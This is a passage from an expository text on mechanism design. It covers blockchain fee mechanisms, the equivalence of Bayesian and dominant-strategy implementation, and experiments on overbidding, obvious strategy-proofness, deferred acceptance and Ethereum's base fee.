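On some newer blockchains, several producers contribute to each block at the same time. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for Leaderless Blockchain Protocols*, Garimidi, Heimbach and Roughgarden (2025) require that following the selection rule be an equilibrium among the producers, and that any substantially different equilibrium leave some of them worse off and none better off. They prove that a mechanism that meets both requirements and also makes truthful bidding dominant can't guarantee any positive share of the highest total value.

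If Ana's fee depends on Ben's bid, a producer can raise her fee by submitting a fake bid. If the protocol destroys every fee, producers lose this incentive, but they also lose their reason to fill the block. The remaining option is a fixed price that pays the producers a fixed amount, which leaves the block empty if every user's valuation is below the price.

Producers can also make threats. Suppose a block has room for everyone, the base fee is 20, and a place is worth 30 to Ana and 25 to Ben. The producer announces that it will leave out anyone who doesn't privately pay it 4. Both are better off paying than being left out, so the producer earns 8 instead of nothing. Ganesh and colleagues point out that tests for collusion don't detect this strategy, because it moves money from users to the producer without raising their joint gain.

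They call a mechanism off-chain influence-proof if the producer can't raise its expected revenue in this way. They prove that, even with unlimited space, no mechanism that ever includes a transaction can combine this property with good incentives for users, good incentives for producers and resistance to deals between the producer and a single user.

Their 2025 paper drops the requirement about deals. Among mechanisms without randomness or encryption, only posted prices then qualify, and the share of the price that the protocol destroys must be set according to the distribution of valuations. A posted price doesn't determine who is included when more people accept it than the block can hold, so no mechanism without randomness or encryption qualifies when block size is limited. Some randomized mechanisms do qualify, but the paper describes the one it constructs as complex and probably impractical.

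### When dominance costs nothing

A seller who runs an honest auction and cares only about average results may lose nothing by requiring dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (Manelli and Vincent, 2010) proves that for any mechanism with a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, there is a dominant-strategy mechanism that gives each participant the same expected chance of trading and the same expected payment, given their own valuation and averaging over everyone else's.

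Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extended the result to other group decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*. The dominant-strategy version gives each participant the same expected utility as the Bayesian version at every valuation, and produces the same expected total surplus. For the result to hold, each person's private information must be a single number that is independent of everyone else's and doesn't affect what the outcome is worth to anyone else. Utility must also be linear in that number and in money.

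In the example, each of two bidders has a low or high valuation with equal probability. The table shows each bidder's chance of getting the item. When the valuations differ, the seller keeps the item half the time.

| Ana's valuation | Ben's valuation is low | Ben's valuation is high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| High | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the item is free, Ana's average chance is 3/8 whichever valuation she reports, so truthful reporting is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. It isn't dominant, because when Ben reports low, she can raise her chance from 1/4 to 1/2 by reporting low too. If every entry is replaced with 3/8, the averages stay the same, but her report no longer affects her chance, so truthful reporting is dominant.

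The general proof also evens out the entries. It uses the allocation rule with the smallest average square among all those with the right averages. If a bidder's chance fell somewhere as her valuation rose, it would have to rise somewhere else to keep the averages right. Shrinking both differences would preserve the averages and lower the average square, so under the chosen rule her chance never falls as her valuation rises. By Myerson's lemma, suitable payments then make truthful reporting dominant. Bidders can choose their reports without knowing the distribution of valuations, though the designer needs it to calculate the averages.

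Gershkov and colleagues also show where the equivalence fails. A Bayes–Nash mechanism can produce a higher total surplus than any dominant-strategy mechanism if valuations are interdependent, and can raise more revenue if each bidder has several valuations. The equivalence also does not hold in general when valuations are correlated or utility isn't linear.

A designer may also care which decision the group makes. In *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011) required the two mechanisms to give each alternative the same expected probability, conditional on each participant's valuation. They proved that this is always possible with two alternatives, but not always with three.

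In one version of their counterexample, each of two participants is equally likely to have a low or a high type. When a participant's type rises by 1, alternative A becomes worth 1/2 more to that participant, B becomes worth 1 more, and V's value doesn't change. The table shows the chance of each alternative, out of 30. The last column is half the chance of A plus the chance of B.

| Types | A | B | V | A/2 + B |
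|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 26 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| One high, one low | 2 | 1 | 27 | 2 |
| Both low | 2 | 9 | 19 | 10 |

Dominance requires that the last column never fall when one participant's type rises, but it falls from 10 to 2 between the bottom row and the middle one. Its average rises from 6 for a low type to 8 for a high type, which is enough for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

A dominant-strategy replacement with the same averages would need at least 6 in the middle row, because the middle and bottom rows must average 6 and the middle row can't be smaller than the bottom row. But a low type's average chance of A is 2, so the middle entry for A can be at most 4. A high type's average chance of B is 1, so the middle entry for B can be at most 2. These entries give the middle row at most 4/2 + 2 = 4, less than the 6 it needs.

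The equivalence also preserves total payments only on average. Some Bayes–Nash mechanisms for shared purchases are efficient and balance their budget in every case, but the corresponding dominant-strategy mechanism balances it only on average, so someone has to cover the deficits and collect the surpluses.

The equivalence also does not cover a block producer's incentives. Gafni and Yaish found in earlier work that when users' valuations are independent and identically distributed, a mechanism can be OCA-proof, give the producer no reason to cheat, and be Bayes–Nash incentive compatible for users. This combination is impossible if the mechanism must instead be dominant-strategy incentive compatible for users.

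### Choosing what to give up

Most of these obstacles in fee design arise because nobody can force the operator to follow the rules. An auction house under legal supervision can run a second-price auction and has little reason to give up dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. For a blockchain, Bahrani and colleagues suggest giving up that property for users, restricting what block producers can do, or adding to the design.

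Giving up exact dominance does little harm when ν is close to zero for most transactions, because users can keep following σ and will rarely miss more than a trivial gain. It requires no new technology and no assumptions about the other bidders. It suits ordinary payments much better than large trades on an exchange.

A designer can also settle for a weaker equilibrium. Garimidi and colleagues propose a first-price auction in which all producers share the fees equally, so each of them wants the block to contain the highest-paying transactions. They prove that if the producers follow the selection rule, the expected total value in equilibrium is at least 63.2% of the maximum, even when valuations are correlated. But users again have to forecast each other's bids, which is more reasonable to ask of professional traders and their software than of someone making one payment.

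The case for weaker equilibria is also strong for public goods. *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) describes the results for Nash equilibrium as more encouraging and cites a 1977 paper in which Groves and Ledyard constructed games with efficient Nash equilibria.

Restricting the block producer preserves the users' simple bid. If users encrypt their transactions and the producer must commit to a block before anyone can decrypt them, all transactions look the same to the producer. An active producer then behaves like a passive one, and the proof of Theorem 3.1 no longer applies. Bahrani and colleagues warn that producers may still learn about transactions from other sources.

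*Boost+* uses trusted hardware instead. Specialists called builders submit programs for assembling blocks, and the hardware runs them on users' transactions while preventing the programs from leaking the transaction data. Truthful bidding is dominant for builders. It is also dominant for users if the system's own program outperforms the builders' programs, or if the users' transactions don't touch the same stored data as anyone else's. The system's own program assembled the most valuable block in 53.2% of cases in a comparison with the algorithms of rbuilder, an existing program. Users no longer have to trust a producer, but the guarantees assume that the hardware keeps data secret and runs the programs correctly.

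Ganesh and colleagues propose letting the producer openly set a reserve price in a second-price auction with encrypted bids. The producer can't see the bids, so it can't place a fake one just below the highest, but it would still like to add a fake bid as a reserve price. With an open reserve, truthful bidding remains dominant for users, and the producer no longer has a reason to use fake bids or private threats. The mechanism still doesn't resist collusion between the producer and users who trust each other.

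Competition might provide similar information. If producers bid for the right to publish a block, the winning bid may roughly reveal the block's value to the winner, and the protocol could use that bid to set fees. This might avoid Theorem 3.1, because step 7 of its proof relies on fees that don't depend on the producer's private values. Bahrani and colleagues leave open whether competition would be enough.

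## Do bidders follow a dominant strategy?

A bidder can't do better than to make a dominant bid, but people may not notice this, and their mistakes affect the other bidders too. Suppose Ben values the book at $8 but bids $9.50 in a second-price auction. Ana should still bid her valuation of $10, but she now pays $9.50 instead of $8. If Ben bids $11, he pays $10 for a book worth $8 to him, and Ana, who values it more, loses.

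Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether Ben has made a mistake, because only he knows his valuation. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the valuations themselves. They privately tell each participant how much money he or she will receive for winning, then compare that amount with the bid.

### Overbidding in second-price auctions

In an early experiment, reported in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987) compared sealed second-price auctions with English auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Both have essentially the same dominant strategy, which is to bid your valuation in a second-price auction and to stay in until the price reaches it in an English auction. Prices in the English auctions matched the theory after a brief period of learning, but prices in the second-price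 auctions stayed above the predicted level.

In *Independent Private Value Auctions* (1993), Kagel and Levin looked at individual bids by MBA students and upper-level economics students in Houston, whose valuations were spread evenly between $0 and $28.30. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67% of bids were above the bidder's valuation, 27% were within five cents of it, and 6% were below. With ten bidders, the figures were 58%, 33% and 10%.

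These students bid systematically. In first-price auctions, about 90% of bids were below the bidder's valuation, as they should be. In second-price auctions, bids rose almost one for one with valuations, but the typical bidder seems to have added about a dollar, even though the recommended strategy was simply to bid the valuation, σ(v) = v. Converting a mechanism into a truthful one therefore doesn't guarantee truthful bids.

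Bidders learn little from experience about the mistake of overbidding. If Ana bids $12 instead of her true value of $10, her result changes only when the highest rival bid falls between the two, and then she is worse off. Kagel and Levin calculated that with five bidders, the winner lost money about 25% of the time, and a given bidder lost money in only about 5% of auctions. Only two of 21 participants bid exactly their valuation in at least the last five rounds.

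Kagel and Levin doubted that people overbid for the thrill of winning, because an English auction should offer the same thrill. They also noted that some earlier experiments reported convergence to truthful bidding, but those experiments prohibited bids above the bidder's valuation.

Bidders still make mistakes when they have no rivals. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, cites an experiment by Cason and Plott (2014) with a procedure that works like a second-price auction against a random price. Participants had to price a card they knew was worth $2, and five out of six got it wrong on their first decision.

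### When dominance is obvious

Why do people do better when the price rises in front of them? Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed an answer that has shaped most of the later research. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged from the first moment at which the two strategies differ. If σ(v) is the recommended plan and b is another plan, the condition at that moment is

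min u(σ(v); v, s) ≥ max u(b; v, s′),

where s and s′ each range over everything the others might do from then on. Ordinary dominance compares the two plans against the same behaviour by the others. Here the recommended plan has to do at least as well even when it meets the worst behaviour and the alternative meets the best. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

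Suppose the price in an ascending auction has reached $6 and Ana values the item at $10. If she quits, she gets zero. If she stays and plans to quit at $10, the worst she can get is also zero. Once the price passes $10, quitting still gives her zero, and staying can't give her more. At every price, she can choose correctly without thinking about what Ben will do.

In the sealed second-price auction, the worst outcome of bidding $10 is to lose and get zero, while the best outcome of bidding $11 is to win the book for nothing, which is worth $10 to Ana. Bidding $10 therefore fails the test for obvious dominance. To see that $10 is the better bid, Ana has to go through the possible rival bids one at a time and notice that whenever $11 would win the book for nothing, $10 would too. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person could recognize it as dominant knowing only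 which outcomes each strategy might lead to, and not which of those outcomes would result from the same moves by the other players.

Whether a user has an obviously dominant choice can depend on how choices are submitted. In the tipless mechanism at a price of 22, a user with a valuation of 30 has an obviously dominant choice if asked only whether to pay 22. If the user has to name a cap and the block might be full, a cap of 30 is not obviously dominant, because it might miss the block while a cap of 25 might get in, even though the rules treat the two caps alike.

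### Li's experiment

The 1987 comparison of sealed and English auctions had only two groups of bidders in each format. Li ran a larger comparison with 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of an ascending auction. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant of its format, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount between $0 and $3 and paid that bid plus the random amount.

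If everyone follows the dominant strategy, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest valuation. The table shows the average gap between the two, in dollars.

| Auction | Sealed bids | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rounds 1–5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard, rounds 6–10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 1–5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant, rounds 6–10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

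These errors are large. Even after five rounds of practice, the average gap under sealed bids was larger than the roughly $4 that a winner in the standard auctions would have expected to make if everyone had bid correctly. The ascending format cut the gap by more than half in every row, including for the variant that nobody had seen before.

The same people also took part in a serial dictatorship, in which participants choose prizes in order of priority and pay nothing. In the sealed version, everyone submits a ranked list and a computer picks for them, so the dominant strategy is to rank the prizes by value. In the OSP version, participants take turns choosing from the prizes that remain. The four prizes were sums of money between $0 and $1.25 that everyone could see. Even so, 36% of the games with lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 7% of the games with turns.

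After a referee asked whether higher stakes would reduce errors, Li recruited 404 more people to play a single game for prizes of up to $15. The error rates were 40% and 8%. A third of those who submitted lists ranked the prizes incorrectly, which cost them $2.30 each on average.

### What makes the ascending auction easier?

Li's result is strong evidence that the auction format affects bidding, but weaker evidence that obviousness is the reason, because an ascending auction differs from a sealed-bid one in several ways. Bidders decide as the price rises, they see it climb step by step, and in Li's version they also saw how many rivals were left.

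Zhang reports that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated these differences by adding a passive clock. Participants submitted a sealed bid, then watched it being applied automatically as the price rose. Since they could no longer act, this was still a sealed second-price auction and not OSP. Yet the passive clock removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed and ascending formats. Letting people bid live, which makes the auction OSP, removed a further 12%, a statistically insignificant amount. Showing them when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%.

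This is hard to reconcile with obviousness as the main explanation. Zhang proposes that people find a dominant bid more easily when they compare neighbouring bids. Bids of $10 and $11 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is between them, and then $11 wins at a loss. The same comparison shows that $11 is better than $12, and so on, so a bidder who keeps moving to the better neighbour arrives at the right bid. Anyone who watches a rising price makes this comparison repeatedly. But people who watch a clock also get feedback on their own bids, and Zhang acknowledges that learning from this feedback could also explain the gain.

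Participants first saw the passive clock after their first bid, and their bidding lagged behind that of live bidders by about one round. Such a clock could help people who bid every week, but someone who sells a house once would see it too late to benefit, unless there were a practice round.

Results outside auctions are also mixed. Zhang's review includes an experiment by Bó and Hakimov (2024) in which an OSP version of serial dictatorship raised the rate of dominant play from 75% to 98%, but participants did not receive better objects. In an experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) on rationing a divisible good, an OSP procedure led to more actions consistent with the dominant strategy, but the group did not reach the intended allocation more often. Some mistakes may not have affected the result, in which case eliminating them would not improve it.

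The definition also misses some kinds of difficulty. Li points out that every multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to give the right answers, however hard they are to work out. Zhang gives an example of an easy choice that the definition excludes. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other player's. Everyone can see that 10 is the best choice, but it isn't obviously dominant, because the lowest payoff from picking 10 is 10, while the highest from picking 9 is 209.

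### Ranking hospitals and universities

Dominant strategies also arise when careers are at stake. Many countries use deferred acceptance to assign students to schools and doctors to hospitals. Each applicant submits a ranked list and applies to the first place on it. Each institution provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next place on their lists. This continues until there are no more rejections. Applicants can't lose a place further down their list by first trying for a better one, so ranking places in order of preference is a dominant strategy for them.

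*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that a substantial share of applicants misreport their preferences. Misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and among those who expect stronger competition. Zhang also cites Rees-Jones (2018) and Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), who found that applicants misreport in deferred acceptance systems even when the stakes are high.

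Mistakes in a real match are hard to count because a submitted list doesn't show the applicant's true preferences. Some mistakes can still be identified from the list, though. Suppose a degree programme appears on the form twice, once with a scholarship and once without. An applicant who ranks the version without the scholarship higher has almost certainly made a mistake, regardless of how much she likes the programme compared with others.

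Putting the two entries in the wrong order harms an applicant only if the programme would have offered her the scholarship, in which case she loses the whole amount. More applicants therefore misreport than are harmed by doing so.

The link with competition suggests that many of these mistakes do little harm. If Cleo leaves the most popular hospital off her list because she has a 2% chance of getting in, she loses something only in that 2% of cases. But she gains nothing by leaving it off, since listing it would not have hurt her chances elsewhere, and if she has underestimated her chances, she could lose much more.

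Some economists doubt that all of this behaviour is a mistake. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, mention models in which people dislike falling short of their expectations. An applicant who would take rejection very hard might reasonably not rank the top hospital first, to avoid getting her hopes up. Her list would then suit her preferences, but the theory in which truthful ranking is dominant assumes she cares only about where she is placed. This can't explain why people misprice a $2 card, but it may explain part of the behaviour in hospital matching.

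### Can a better explanation help?

Every dominant-strategy mechanism offers each participant a menu of outcomes that her own report can't change. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) suggests explaining the rules to participants in terms of this menu. In deferred acceptance, for example, the other applicants' lists determine which places are open to an applicant, Ana, and she gets the one she ranked highest. This makes it easy to see that she should rank the places honestly.

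Gonczarowski and colleagues tested this idea on 542 people, some online and some at Cornell University. Each participant competed with three computerized players for four prizes. Participants received one of five explanations, played ten rounds for money, and answered 18 questions about whether misreporting could ever help. The rules of the game were the same for everyone.

| Explanation | Average score on the questions | Rankings in order of value |
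|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Full procedure, traditional version | 56% | 56% |
| Full procedure, menu version | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategy-proofness, in everyday words | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the procedure | 71% | 59% |

Of the people who studied the traditional procedure, 76% worked out the result of an example without mistakes on their first attempt. Yet as a group they scored barely higher on the questions than people who had learned almost nothing, so being able to calculate an outcome doesn't mean knowing that you can't improve it by misreporting.

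The short menu explanation taught this fact best, but even then people ranked the prizes correctly only 59% of the time. Among participants who answered fewer than about three quarters of the questions correctly, roughly half of the rankings were in order of value, and a somewhat better score made little difference. Above that level, most participants ranked the prizes correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Part of this gap probably exists because people who reason well are likely to do better on both tasks. Still, the menu explanation moved the most participants into the range where both scores were high.

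In auctions, the approach has been less successful. Zhang reports that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told bidders in a second-price auction that the others' bids set a price and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at that price. With five bidders, this worked no better than the usual description, although a similar explanation helped in a vote decided by the median. Zhang's explanation is that bidders still have to name one figure and nothing leads them to compare it with the next higher one, though the null result could have other causes.

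A simpler remedy is to recommend σ to bidders. Li gave participants no recommendation, and Gonczarowski and colleagues kept strategic advice out of all five explanations. Their results therefore show how well people find σ for themselves, not how many would follow it on the advice of a trustworthy source. Bidders may be hard to convince, and they have some reason to be sceptical. Li mentions that Google's advertising material once seemed to imply that its auction was strategy-proof when it was not.

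### Ethereum before and after the base fee

On Ethereum, software can do much of the work of choosing a bid. Before August 2021, a user's wallet had to estimate a winning bid in a first-price auction. Since the switch to the base-fee mechanism, it can read the base fee from the previous block and fill in a small tip. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, recorded when each transaction first appeared in the public pool and when it entered a block, and compared the data from just before and just after the switch.

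Fees within each block became significantly more uniform as more users adopted the new type of bid. Liu and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the prices a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list when ranked from lowest to highest. Waiting times also fell. The overall level of fees changed little, as one would expect, since a new payment rule doesn't create more space for the same demand.

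Users could still submit the old type of bid, a single price paid in full, and those who did so paid more. Suppose the base fee is 20 and Ana's valuation is 30. If she bids 30 as a single price, she pays 30. If she sets 30 as her cap and adds a tip of 2, she pays 22. Part of the saving therefore comes from the new bid format and would occur even if users understood the mechanism no better than before. The users who switched early may also have been better informed or less hurried than the others.

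Liu and colleagues name easier bidding and flexible block sizes as possible reasons for the shorter waits. The same upgrade doubled the maximum block size from 15 to 30 million gas while keeping the target at 15 million, so blocks could absorb sudden bursts of demand.

They also found that bids after the change were consistent with the recommended strategy, in which the cap is the user's valuation and the tip covers the producer's cost. This is informative about tips, because the right tip doesn't depend on the user, but it can't be conclusive about caps, because no one can observe the valuations. A cap of 42 could come from a user who values the transaction at 42 or from a wallet that automatically doubles the base fee and adds the tip.

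The difference can cost money. Suppose a wallet sets that cap of 42 for Ana, whose transaction is worth 30 to her. If the transaction enters the next block, she pays 22, just as she would with a cap of 30. If it waits through four full blocks, the base fee rises to about 32, and she pays about 34 for something worth 30. A cap equal to her valuation would have kept the transaction out.

So software can supply the formula min{r + μ, v} and every number in it except v. In a block with room, it doesn't even need an exact v. It can show Ana a price of 22 and let her accept or decline, as an Amazon shopper does. It needs her actual limit only if the price might change before her transaction gets in. In a crowded block, the guarantee for this formula fails, and the software would also have to forecast other people's bids.

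### What to test before relying on σ

A designer can assign valuations to a group of testers, as experimenters do. For the tipless mechanism at a price of 22, some testers might have a valuation of 30, some 22.10 and some 15, and they would earn real money for good results. They should use the actual screens and instructions, including any default bids, because small changes in presentation have had larger effects than some changes in the rules. They should also be able to make any bid the real system will accept. A trial that blocks bids above the valuation, as some early auction experiments did, can't detect overbidding, which is the most common error.

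The results should include how much mistakes cost the bidder as well as how many there are. A tester with a valuation of 30 who stays out loses 8, while one with a valuation of 22.10 loses only 0.10. The effect on other people needs a separate measure, such as how often the item goes to the person who values it most, because a bidder can overbid without losing anything and still raise the price for the winner.

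If most users will take part only once, results from first attempts should be reported separately. If users will return often, later rounds are more relevant, though the second-price experiments give little reason to expect that practice alone will correct overbidding. The testers should also resemble the eventual users. In the experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, the online participants understood less than the Cornell students and gained less from the better explanations.

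It also helps to ask testers a few practical questions, such as whether they might sometimes do better by ranking their favourite prize second. Answers to practical questions predicted behaviour much better than answers to abstract ones. If many testers answer incorrectly, the designer could try a menu explanation, a recommended bid or a yes-or-no choice at a stated price, then repeat the trial with new people.
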